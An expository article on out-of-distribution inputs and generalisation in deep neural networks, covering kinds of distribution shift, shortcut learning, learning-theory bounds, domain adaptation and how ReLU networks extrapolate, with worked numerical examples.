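# Out-of-distribution inputs and generalisation in deep networks, judged by human expectations

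## What out-of-distribution, generalisation and human expectation mean

A deep neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To build one that labels photographs, engineers collect photographs with the right words attached, such as "cow". A training procedure then adjusts the parameters until the program's outputs match the words, without anyone writing down a rule for recognising a cow. Generalisation is how the trained network responds to inputs that were not among the training examples. Nearly all of the network's usefulness comes from these responses, since someone already knew the answers to the training examples.

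An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different source than the training examples, such as a cartoon given to a network trained only on photographs. Networks often do badly on such inputs, but calling a result bad assumes a standard for judging it. A network can fail on a picture that any child finds ordinary. It can also apply what it learned to new pictures with perfect consistency and still give answers that people reject. Whether an input is unfamiliar and whether an answer is acceptable are therefore separate questions that need separate definitions.

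### Distributions, loss and two kinds of test

Most of the theory concerns supervised learning, where every input has a correct answer. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) starts such a problem from a distribution over pairs of inputs and answers, a loss function and a set of candidate rules. The distribution is the set of probabilities with which a source produces inputs and their correct answers. For example, a camera beside a Dutch meadow takes many photographs of cows and grass but hardly any of camels, and its distribution assigns a probability to every possible pair of photograph and label. Researchers never see the whole distribution. They have a sample from it, the training set, and usually hold back a second sample, the test set.

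The loss, ℓ(f(x), y), measures how far the network's output f(x) is from the correct answer y. For a classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, the simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Training lowers the average loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). But people care about the risk, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where E is the average over every pair the source could produce, weighted by probability. A network that memorised its training set would have zero training loss but could have a very high risk, which the held-back test set is meant to detect.

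Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, measures generalisation by the gap between a network's performance on training cases and its performance on new ones. The gap is useful but incomplete, because a network that performs equally badly on both has no gap. Anyone who says that a network generalises well should therefore also state the standard they are using, such as 95% accuracy or a radiologist's performance.

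Let P(X, Y) be the distribution of inputs X and answers Y in training, and Q(X, Y) their distribution in testing or use. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) calls a test in-distribution if P(X, Y) = Q(X, Y) and out-of-distribution (OOD) if the two differ. Any such difference is a distribution shift. Arjovsky gives the example of a translation program that learns from United Nations documents. New UN documents make an in-distribution test, while requests from ordinary users make an OOD test if they differ statistically in any way, even if only in how often certain words appear or how long the sentences are.

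If data counts as OOD whenever its source differs in any way from the training source, then almost every use of a network outside the laboratory is OOD, since no two real sources match in every probability. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise this definition and warn that people may believe they have made progress on OOD data when the progress holds only in limited cases. They propose four separate types of OOD data in its place. The plain definition is still the best starting point, because it is exact and because it shows that "out-of-distribution" describes a relation between two sources rather than a property of any one picture.

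The word "generalisation" also has several meanings. Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in neural networks*, orders them from generalising to new samples of the same population, through new distributions and new domains, to new tasks, new types of data and finally abstract reasoning, and notes that authors use these terms in differing and overlapping ways. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, distinguish the process of forming a rule from examples, the resulting rule, and the application of that rule to new data. People who ask whether a network generalises as they would want are asking about its application to new data, but the answer usually depends on which rule the network learned.

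### When a single input counts as out-of-distribution

P and Q can differ even if no single input reveals the difference. Suppose half the training images show stars and half show moons, while the test set has nine stars for every moon. The test set is OOD, yet every image in it could have come from the training source. Calling a single input OOD therefore requires a criterion that the definition of distribution shift doesn't supply. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) frames this criterion as a statistical test that declares an input x OOD if φ(x) < k, where φ is a chosen function that assigns a number to each input and k is a chosen threshold.

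A natural candidate for φ is the density p(x), roughly how thickly the training distribution is packed around x. Inputs with low density then count as OOD. Zhang and Wischik (2022) show how this goes wrong in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. Suppose the training data are numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the new data come from a much narrower bell curve with the same mean and variance ε². Under the training curve, the average log density is −½ log 2π − ½ for fresh data from the training source and −½ log 2π − ε²/2 for the new data. With ε = 0.1, these are about −1.42 and −0.92. The new data are rated more typical than data from the training source because they lie close to the mean, where the training curve is highest.

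Low density is a fair test for outliers, which are points that are rare under the training distribution, and Zhang and Wischik accept that use. But being an outlier is different from coming from another distribution. With many variables, even the region of highest density may contain almost no training examples. In a high-dimensional normal distribution, for example, density peaks at the centre, but almost all samples lie in a thin shell around it.

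Another common criterion is the range of the training data. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, says that a model interpolates when an input resembles its training data and extrapolates when the input lies outside them. For example, a model that learns a sine wave from points between −π and π makes wrong predictions outside that interval. It is easy to tell whether a single number is within the range, but much harder for a photograph of a million pixels. Mathematicians can define the range exactly as the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains every training point, but training data can also have gaps in the middle, such as a missing breed or population. Some researchers instead use human judgement to decide which inputs are OOD. Calling an input OOD therefore always depends on a criterion, and in loose usage it means only that similar inputs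 were rare or absent in training.

### What can change between training and use

We can split the joint distribution of inputs X and answers Y into P(X), how often each input occurs, and P(Y | X), which answer is correct for a given input. We can also split it into P(Y), how common each answer is, and P(X | Y), what the inputs with a given answer look like. The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these parts changes.

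- In covariate shift the inputs change, and the correct answer for any given input stays the same. Tamang and colleagues imagine a classifier whose training photographs show dogs sitting in front of grass. In use it meets a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. It is still a dog.
- In label shift some answers become more or less common, while the inputs that go with each answer look as they did before. A program that learned to diagnose flu from summer patients will meet far more flu in January, though a case of flu looks the same.
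- In concept shift the same input acquires a different correct answer. "Who is the president of the United States?" keeps its wording after an inauguration and needs a new reply.
- New classes can appear. Tamang and colleagues' example is a fox, given to a classifier that knows only dogs and cats. Such a classifier rests on what Valdenegro-Toro calls the closed set assumption, that no classes exist beyond those in the training set, so it will output "dog" or "cat" and be wrong either way.

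Researchers use these terms inconsistently, so a paper's formula is a safer guide to what it means than the term it uses. Tamang and colleagues group the fox with concept shift because, they say, both change the link between inputs and answers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines label shift by the formula above, but its example is the arrival of a new class, which is a different kind of shift. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He found little consensus on formal definitions and made their own division into background shift and semantic shift.

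Labelling an input "out-of-distribution" (OOD) does not specify how it differs from the training data. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error, the label does not specify whether the change is in the starting conditions, what the system can observe, the effects of its actions, or the reward. The label also covers anything outside the training distribution. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) notes that the possible OOD inputs are therefore infinite, so researchers have to test with a stand-in dataset, and a good score on one stand-in may be weak evidence of performance on another.

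Out-of-distribution data can be closer to or farther from the training set. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) measures this distance with CLIP, a network that represents images and captions as points in a common space, and uses it to sort image collections into near, mid and far. The same collection can fall into different groups depending on the training set. Photographs of house numbers were mid for networks trained on the CIFAR collections of small object photographs, but far for networks trained on another collection, TinyImageNet.

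How much accuracy a network loses on OOD data can depend on what changed between training and testing. Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained six standard image networks to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities, with hair colour as the feature that ought not to matter. In one experiment, the training photographs covered only some hair colours and the test photographs had the rest. Average accuracy fell from 97.9% on in-distribution photographs to 87.8%. In another, all the hair colours appeared in training, but colour was correlated with gender, and the test set changed that correlation. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 28.3%. Both tests are OOD, but accuracy fell much further in the second, even though its in-distribution accuracy was higher.

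### Three rules for telling stars from moons

Hair colour had been a good predictor in training, and the networks used it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a simpler example, in which a small network was trained to distinguish images of stars from images of moons. It had three fully connected layers, meaning that every unit in one layer is linked to every unit in the next. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but no better than random guessing when position no longer indicated the shape.

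At least three rules would have fitted the training images. A network could go by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller than the stars), or by location. People typically go by shape, which was also the intended rule, meaning the one the task's designers wanted the network to learn. The network learned location. No in-distribution test can distinguish these rules, however many images it contains, but an OOD test can. The pixel-counting rule fails when the sizes are randomised, and the location rule fails when the positions are randomised.

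Geirhos and colleagues use the toy to sort decision rules into four sets, each contained in the one before it.

1. All possible rules, useless ones included. Answering "star" whenever the image contains a white pixel is such a rule, since moons have white pixels too.
2. Rules that get the training set right. Some of these merely overfit: they fail on fresh images from the very same distribution.
3. Rules that also get fresh in-distribution images right. Shape, pixel count and location all qualify.
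4. The intended rule, which continues to work as intended when the distribution shifts.

A shortcut is a rule that works on in-distribution data but departs from the intended rule elsewhere. Location is one, and so is pixel count. The innermost set is the awkward one. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", and that for complex problems people mostly cannot write it down. (If they could, they would not need machine learning.)

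Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the training data equally well. Geirhos and colleagues trace it to the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation procedure. By their account, a convolutional network would not have taken the shortcut in the toy example, because it slides the same small filters across the whole image, which makes location hard to use. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one simple predictor. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, adjusts the parameters a little after each small batch of examples and favours simple functions.

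Zhao gives the general form of the simplicity argument. Two rules can both reach zero training loss but have different complexity scores Ω. If training keeps lowering Ω while the loss stays at zero, the network can move from the more complex rule to the simpler one. Zhao calls this a schematic statement, not a complete theorem for deep networks, and applies it to a favourable case, in which the network moves from memorisation to a genuine rule. But the argument doesn't show that the simpler rule is the one people want. In a fully connected network every pixel has its own set of weights, so a rule based on location may well be simpler than one based on shape.

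Geirhos and colleagues also say that a network could not possibly distinguish the intended rule from the shortcut using the training data. That is true for stars and moons, but less clear in a case Arjovsky describes. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, so a network can learn "green" as a shortcut for "cow" and then fail on cows at the beach. But if the photographs come from two countries, with 80% of the cows on grass in one and 90% in the other, the link between cows and grass differs between the countries, while the link between cows and their shape does not. A training method given the country of each photograph could in principle use that difference to ignore the grass, but pooling all the photographs removes the information it would need.

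### Failing in a direction

The star-and-moon network kept applying its location rule when the stars moved. If the objects land equally often in star corners and moon corners, a network that goes only by location gets half of them right. That score looks like blind guessing, even though the network follows its rule every time. Geirhos and colleagues therefore call such cases "a failure to generalise in the intended direction", rather than a failure to learn or to generalise at all. Another of their examples is an abstract pattern that standard image networks classify as "guitar" with high certainty, which is in a sense impressive generalisation. Unintended generalisation means consistently applying a learned rule to new inputs in a way people did not want.

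Valdenegro-Toro is more pessimistic, holding that a model outside its training data is basically guessing and almost guaranteed to fail. The results of Hu and colleagues are evidence against guessing, at least in their setting. Guessing randomly between men and women would score about 50%, but their networks scored 28.3%. In a parallel experiment with coloured digits, where colour had matched the answer in training, the average was 0.28%. Scores that low come from consistently applying a wrong rule, not from guessing. However, Hu and colleagues built those tests around a shortcut they already knew about. Geirhos and colleagues argue from collected examples and don't count how many OOD errors follow a rule that anyone can state. The sine wave is also a real case, and there the model has very little information past π. The claim about direction is strongest when someone can name the learned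 rule beforehand and predict the errors from it.

Ilievski and colleagues describe such errors as undergeneralisation and overgeneralisation. A model undergeneralises when its output changes in response to something that should not matter, such as a slight disturbance of the camera. It overgeneralises when it ignores a difference that does matter and makes a confident false prediction. A model that labels a star as a moon because the star is in the corner where moons appeared in training does both, since it relies on position and ignores shape.

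### Familiar inputs and acceptable answers

The same toy yields an example for every combination of familiar or unfamiliar input with accepted or rejected answer.

| | People accept the answer | People reject the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A star in its usual corner; the network outputs "star" | A star that someone mislabelled as a moon in the training set; the network reproduces "moon" |
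| Unfamiliar input | A larger star in its usual corner; the network outputs "star" | A star in a moon's corner; the network outputs "moon" |

The network's correct answer for the larger star, whose size is new, is only weak evidence of successful OOD generalisation. Shape, pixel count and location all give "star" here, so the answer is no evidence about which rule the network has. An OOD test can distinguish between rules only if they give different answers. The star in the moon's corner is more informative, because location gives "moon" and the other two rules give "star". Separating shape from pixel count would require another image, a star as small as a moon.

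The mislabelled star is a different kind of error. A network that went purely by location would correctly output "star" for it, so to reproduce the false label, the network must have memorised something about that particular image. Valdenegro-Toro lists incorrect labels among the ordinary limits of trained models, and Ilievski and colleagues observe that memorisation includes noise as well as facts. The false answer scores as correct in training because the loss compares the output with the recorded label. People would still reject the answer, but even perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs would not catch it, because the input is familiar and the distribution has not shifted.

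### Three meanings of human expectation

"People accept the answer" doesn't specify which people, or what they are comparing the answer with. Human expectation can mean the answer people would give to the same input, the rule the designers intended, or what users predict the system will do. For a star in its usual corner, all three are the same, so it is easy to confuse them.

Human expectations can differ when a star is placed in a moon's corner. People would answer "star". The designers also want "star", because they intended the network to classify by shape. A user who has worked with the network for a month may have noticed that its answers depend on the corner, and so predicts "moon". If the network outputs "moon", it contradicts the human answer and the designers' rule but matches the user's prediction.

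What a network's designers intend can also differ from what ordinary judges expect. Geirhos and colleagues point out that agreement with the human decision rule is not always the aim, and that in medicine or safety-critical work people may want better than human performance. If most doctors would see nothing on a scan but a biopsy later finds a tumour, a network that outputs "tumour" contradicts the answer people would give but follows the rule its designers intended. The annotator who mislabelled the star did answer "moon", so "the answer people would give" has to mean the answer of a majority, of careful people, or of experts.

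The designers do not always have a rule for what the network should do. Ilievski and colleagues note that human intentions are not necessarily well-formed or static, and that the information an AI system provides can change them. The designers of the star-and-moon task did not have to decide what the network should do with a comet, so there may be no intended answer for it to violate. Geirhos and colleagues therefore require a good OOD test to have a well-defined intended solution. Training on natural images and testing on white noise satisfies the definition of OOD, but no output would be right.

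Each meaning also needs its own evidence. To learn what answer people would give, a researcher has to show people the same inputs. Testing whether a network follows the designers' rule requires a task where someone can state that rule, and inputs on which alternative rules give different answers. To learn what users predict, a researcher has to ask them before the output appears. Good results on one measure do not carry over to the others. A network can match the human answer on nineteen images in twenty and still surprise its users if they expected the twentieth to be easy. A poor system can match its users' predictions perfectly if it fails on every night-time photograph and they all know that it does.

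## What mathematics can and cannot guarantee outside the training data

Learning theory provides a guarantee for new inputs from the same source as the training data. Suppose we have a fixed set of candidate rules, say 1,000 ways of telling spam from ordinary email, and m training examples drawn independently from one distribution. A rule's training error is the share of those m examples it gets wrong. Its true error, or risk, is the probability that it gets a new example from that distribution wrong. The guarantee limits the gap between the two errors for all 1,000 rules at once.

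Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove it in two steps. Take one rule, chosen before anyone looks at the data. Its training error is an average of m independent zeros and ones, so it behaves like the share of heads in m tosses of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, puts the probability of missing the true error by more than ε at no more than 2e^(−2mε²). The second step allows for the number of rules. The probability that at least one of |H| rules misses by more than ε is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, 2|H|e^(−2mε²). Lecture notes from the University at Buffalo set this sum equal to δ, the accepted risk of being wrong, and solve for the gap:

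ε = √( ln(2|H|/δ) / 2m )

With 1,000 rules, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the logarithm is ln 40,000, or about 10.6. Dividing by 20,000 gives 0.00053, whose square root is 0.023. So with 95% confidence, no rule's true error is more than about 2.3 percentage points from its training error. A filter that misjudged 4% of the training emails will misjudge at most 6.3% of new ones.

Going from a thousand rules to a million widens the gap only to 3.0 points. But a deep network's parameters can be set in far more than a million ways. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives a rough count. If a computer stores each parameter in 64 bits, d parameters allow at most 2^(64d) rules. For a network with a million parameters and 10,000 examples, the formula then gives a gap of about 4,700 percentage points. This is valid as an upper limit but useless, because the gap can't exceed 100 points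 anyway.

One way to fix this is to base the bound on the length of each rule's description instead of the number of rules. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) uses a bound of this kind, which replaces ln |H| with the length of the shortest program that computes the rule. If that program is 1,000 bits long and there are a million examples, the true error exceeds the training error by at most 1.9 percentage points, however many parameters the network has. Networks can therefore have meaningful guarantees if training has pushed them towards compressible rules.

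All of these results rely on the assumption of a single distribution at the same step. The average error over the training examples estimates the true error only because both refer to the same source. If the network then receives emails from another source, the 2.3 points are still correct, but they apply to emails it no longer receives. The location rule for stars and moons would pass any such test and still get half its answers wrong once the shapes moved. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) concludes that any theory of out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation has to restrict the type and degree of shift, because no model can generalise to test data that bear no resemblance to its training data.

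### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

Researchers often cite the "no free lunch" theorems as proof that learning without assumptions is hopeless. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner has tried six kinds and has to predict whether the other two are tasty. Each could be tasty or not, so there are four possible cases. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right about both kinds in one case, right about one kind in two cases, and wrong about both in the last. Its average error is therefore one half, even if it found all six kinds disgusting and predicts that the other two will be delicious.

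The average comes out this way because it weights every possible labelling equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree with earlier critics that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since the learner can only guess about the next bowl, however many it has tried. David Wolpert, who proved the original theorems, replied that anyone who uses an algorithm has to show that it suits the actual world. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) agrees, and denies that there is any a priori basis for preferring one scientist's way of generalising to another's. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that equal weights are also an assumption about the world, which Wolpert never justified. That seems right, and a theorem that assumes a world without regularities is a poor reason to distrust a spam filter in a world that has them.

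A weaker statement holds without the equal weights. Every procedure that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another procedure does well. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives a version in which the learner sees fewer than half of the possible inputs. For any such learner, there is a distribution on which some rule makes no errors, but the learner has at least a one in seven chance of an error rate of 12.5% or more. Every learner therefore needs an inductive bias, which will be wrong in some situations.

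This is consistent with the 2.3-point guarantee, which limits the gap between training error and later error but doesn't make either small. If every label were decided by a coin toss, most of the 1,000 spam rules would score near 50% both in training and afterwards.

Goldblum and colleagues argue that the data people care about are far from random. Fewer than one in 500,000 random bit strings can be shortened by 20 bits. Yet by using trained networks as compressors, they encoded the labels of two standard image collections and most of their tabular datasets in far fewer bits than random labels would need. They also rearranged tabular data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, into the shape of images and fed them to convolutional networks, which were designed for photographs. The networks still generalised, with a provable bound on their error. These results suggest that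 a broad preference for simple rules suits a wide range of real problems.

Goldblum and colleagues treat the no free lunch theorem and OOD failure as separate issues. The textbook theorem assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, so it doesn't address distribution shift. The compressibility of real data explains why a learner that prefers simple rules does well on more data of the same kind, but not which of two simple rules will remain accurate on other kinds of data.

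### A bound that includes the shift

A guarantee for a changed distribution has to contain some measure of the change. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived one for classifiers with two possible answers. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the email of existing users (the source) and then serves a new user (the target). For any rule h in a class H of candidate rules, leaving out a term for sampling error,

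target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

- The source error is the probability that h misjudges an email from the source.
- The divergence, d, measures how differently the rules in H behave on the two kinds of email. Take any two rules and find how often they disagree on source emails and how often they disagree on target emails. The divergence is twice the largest difference that any pair shows. If one pair disagrees on 5% of source emails and 25% of target emails, and no pair shows a larger difference, d is 0.40.
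- The best joint error, λ, is the smallest total of source error and target error that any single rule in H achieves. If the best rule misjudges 1% of each kind of email, λ is 0.02.

For a filter with a source error of 0.05, the bound is 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.27. The proof compares the filter with the best joint rule. On source emails, the filter is wrong 5% of the time and the best joint rule 1%, so they disagree on at most 6%. Moving to the target can raise their disagreement by at most half the divergence (0.20), to 26%. The best joint rule is wrong on 1% of the target emails, so the filter is wrong on at most 27%. This is only an upper limit, and the filter may well be as accurate for the new user as it was before.

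The bound is useful only if its terms can be estimated. Labelled source emails give the source error. The divergence needs only unlabelled emails from both sides, and Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate such a quantity by training a classifier to tell source from target. If the classifier can barely separate them, the divergence is small. But the estimate needs a lot of data. The full theorem adds the term 4√((2v ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ))/m′), where m′ is the number of unlabelled emails from each side and v is the VC dimension of H. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is, as the largest number of inputs that the rules in H can label in every possible way. For a very modest class with v = 10, at 95% confidence, 10,000 emails from each side make this term 0.57, which alone exceeds the 0.5 error rate of a coin toss. With a million emails from each side, the term falls to 0.07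 and the whole bound to 0.34.

Nobody can know the best joint error, λ, without labelled target data. Suppose a new user receives the same emails as everyone else but disagrees with them about whether each one is spam. The divergence is zero because the emails are the same. But a rule that is wrong on 5% of the source emails is wrong on 95% of this user's. Every rule's two errors add up to 1, so λ is 1. Without labels, this user is indistinguishable from one who agrees with everyone else. Ben-David and colleagues expect such differences in labelling to be small in practice, and they are probably right about spam. But this is an assumption about what people will accept, and nobody can check it with any amount of unlabelled email.

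Even when λ is small, the bound is little help in choosing between rules, because it depends on a rule h only through h's source error. The shape rule and the location rule for stars and moons both have zero source error, so they have the same upper bound on target error, even though only one of them still works on the target data.

Labelled examples from the target help. Ben-David and colleagues also analyse a learner that minimises a weighted sum, α times the target error plus 1 − α times the source error. This sum differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). With the figures above, that bound is 0.22 for training on source emails alone (α = 0) and 0.11 for equal weights. However, the target sample is usually small, so weighting it more heavily makes the learner more sensitive to chance patterns in it.

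### Is everything extrapolation?

Geometrically, a network interpolates when a new input lies inside the convex hull of the training set, and extrapolates when it lies outside. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that interpolation almost never happens in more than about 100 dimensions, which challenges the common assumption that networks do well because they interpolate.

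Bárány and Füredi proved a theorem about points drawn uniformly at random from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point lands inside the convex hull of the earlier ones goes to 1 if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d earlier points, and to 0 if there are fewer. For d = 100, this threshold is about 11 trillion points. The CIFAR training set has 50,000 photographs, each a point in 3,072 dimensions.

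Even if photographs occupy only a thin, curved sheet with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images, that may not reduce the number of examples needed. Balestriero and colleagues tested an extreme case, points along a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions. The number of examples needed still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the whole curve.

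Another objection is that the analysis should look at features instead of pixels, because a network converts an image into a list of features before classifying it. A test of this objection used small random subsets of the 512 features from a standard image network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The table shows the percentage of test images inside the hull of the training images.

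| Number of features | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 20 | 52% | 21% | 26% |
| 30 | 14% | 0% | 1% |

Nearly all the photographs already fall outside with only 30 of the 512 features. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the models people use are always extrapolating. They also conclude that extrapolation can't be a sign of poor generalisation, since some of these models perform better than humans. *Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise found that classifying images requires extrapolation in a space of 64 features, and described the extent of this extrapolation as "significant yet limited".

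The result is sound, but it is stronger evidence that the convex hull of the training data is a poor measure of novelty than that networks handle novel inputs well. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already pointed out that in high dimensions, even new samples from the training distribution fall outside the hull, because most of a shape's volume lies near its boundary. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls the hull "ultimately useless" once there are more dimensions than examples. An ordinary test photograph and a cartoon can both lie outside the hull, so lying outside it can't explain why a network handles the photograph and fails on the cartoon.

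In pixel space, the hull also has the opposite problem of including images that don't look like real scenes. It contains the midpoint between any two training images, so the pixel-by-pixel average of a cow photograph and a bus photograph counts as interpolation, even though it looks like a double exposure. Balestriero and colleagues themselves end by asking for geometric definitions that fit generalisation better. The claim that all learning is extrapolation is therefore true under the hull-based definition, but it is almost no help in predicting whether a particular answer will be acceptable.

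### Straight lines beyond the data

Theory can describe some networks' outputs far from the training data quite exactly. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Together, these units compute a function made of straight pieces joined at kinks. Far enough out in any direction, each unit's output stays either positive or zero, so there are no more kinks and the network's output continues in a straight line.

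In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that when a two-layer ReLU network is trained by gradient descent, the slope of its output along any ray from the origin approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t. The proof assumes that the network is infinitely wide and trained in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the outputs became straight almost immediately outside the training range, and a straight line accounted for more than 99% of their variation.

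Suppose a ReLU network has learned x² from examples between −2 and 2, and its last straight piece joins (1, 1) to (2, 4). That piece has slope 3, so if the network continues along it, its output at x = 10 is 4 + 3 × 8 = 28, while 10² is 100. Extra units can make the fit within the range arbitrarily close, but a straight continuation would still be far too low at x = 10, because x² eventually outgrows any straight line. Even if the network left (2, 4) with slope 4, the true slope of x² there, it would output only 36.

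By the same argument, a ReLU network can extrapolate a linear target correctly. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised two-layer network learns a linear function everywhere, given enough data, if the training examples extend in every direction from the origin. This matters because the network can bend at the origin, with a different slope on each side. When some input features were always positive in training, or one never varied, extrapolation failed even for linear targets. Xu and colleagues connect this to shortcuts, because if camels appear only in deserts, some combinations of features are missing and the condition no longer holds.

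The straight lines come from the ReLU units, not from learning in general. In the same paper, two-layer networks whose units square their input extrapolated quadratic functions well. Four-layer networks of the same units did not, because squaring a square gives a higher power. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a measurement in which a GELU network's output diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit, a smoothed version of ReLU, rises in a straight line on one side and flattens to zero on the other.

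### Drift towards a constant

A classifier's confidence can grow as its input moves away from the training data if its outputs grow linearly. *Exactness at Inference* cites a proof by Hein and colleagues that ReLU networks can be arbitrarily confident far from their training data. But in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found roughly the opposite in practice. As inputs became less like the training data, outputs often moved towards one fixed value, usually close to what they call the optimal constant solution. This is the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For ten equally common classes, it is a probability of 10% for each.

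They tested this on eight datasets of images and text, with three loss functions. The shifts included added noise, sketches in place of photographs, and reviews from a different population. To measure how far each test set was from the training set, they trained a small separate model to tell the two apart. The easier the two were to separate, the closer the network's outputs were to the constant. Besides lower confidence, they found that networks predicting a number with a margin of error gave wider margins as the shift grew.

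Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to a signal that shrinks as it passes through the network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant called a bias. After training, the weights respond strongly to a few patterns that are common in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns less well, so less of its signal gets through each layer, and the losses compound. If each of ten layers passes on 80% as much as it would for a familiar input, the final signal is only about 11% as strong as it would be for that familiar input. The output then depends mostly on the biases. When the researchers set the signal in a late layer to zero, the network's output closely matched the optimal constant.

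The conflict with Hein's result is smaller than it looks, because the two results concern different ways of leaving the training data. Hein and colleagues follow an input to infinity, whereas Kang and colleagues assume in their theory that every input lies within a ball of radius 1. This restriction matters because their main theorem is about ReLU networks without biases, where doubling every number in the input exactly doubles the output. A real image can't go to infinity, since its pixels have a maximum brightness, and it usually becomes unfamiliar through its content. For photographs, the drift is therefore the more relevant result, though it is only a tendency. Kang and colleagues found that it fails for adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool the network, and they don't claim to know in general when it holds.

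It also does not fit the hair-colour experiment by Hu and colleagues, whose networks did worse than guessing when the correlation changed. Every hair colour in that test had appeared in training, so the signal probably remained strong and the networks relied on the wrong cue.

Whether people would welcome this drift towards a constant output depends on what that output means. Kang and colleagues gave a network ten image classes and the option to abstain, with a reward of 1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Always choosing the same class earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average. When a network is trained to predict these rewards, its predictions therefore drift towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so it abstains more often as the images get noisier. A standard classifier had no option to abstain. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images,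 but the network that could abstain did increasingly better than the classifier as the shift grew. It was cautious on unfamiliar images because its designers had built caution into the reward, though abstaining, while tolerable, is still worse than giving the right answer.

### When new combinations and larger inputs are provably safe

Compositional generalisation means handling unfamiliar combinations of familiar things, such as a cow on a beach. Dong and Ma (2022) note in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* that, without further assumptions, even a two-layer network has no guarantee on inputs that its training distribution doesn't cover. They prove a guarantee for models of the form f(x) = Σ fᵢ(xᵢ), which add up separate contributions from each feature or group of features. Each fᵢ can be any function. The guarantee holds even if the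 combinations of features change a great deal between training and use, as long as each feature alone keeps roughly the same distribution and the features are not too strongly correlated in training.

A toy price list shows what each condition contributes. Suppose a red square costs 5, a red circle 7 and a blue square 6. If colour and shape contribute separately, a circle costs 2 more than a square, so a blue circle must cost 8. If they can interact, a blue circle could cost anything, and no amount of data about the other three would help. Now suppose the list contains only red circles and blue squares. Colour and shape still contribute separately, but they are perfectly correlated, so nobody can tell how much of the price difference is due to each, and the price of a blue circle is again unpredictable.

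Generalising to larger inputs is a related problem, usually called length generalisation when the inputs are sequences. Xu and colleagues studied it for graph neural networks, which work on points joined by links, such as towns joined by roads. Earlier researchers had found that these networks could handle much larger graphs than those in training, which is puzzling if their building blocks can only extrapolate in straight lines.

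The shortest route through a road network shows how this can work. In each round, a standard method updates every town's distance by adding the length of each incoming road to the shortest distance found so far for the town at the other end, then keeping the smallest total. If one neighbour is at distance 3 and connected by a road of length 4, and another is at distance 5 and connected by a road of length 1, the totals are 7 and 6, so the town's new distance is 6. The same step works for ten towns or ten thousand. Adding is linear, and taking the minimum is nonlinear. If the designers build the minimum into the network, the trained part only has to learn addition, which a ReLU network can extrapolate. Otherwise, the trained part must also learn to approximate the minimum, and may succeed only within the range of its training data.

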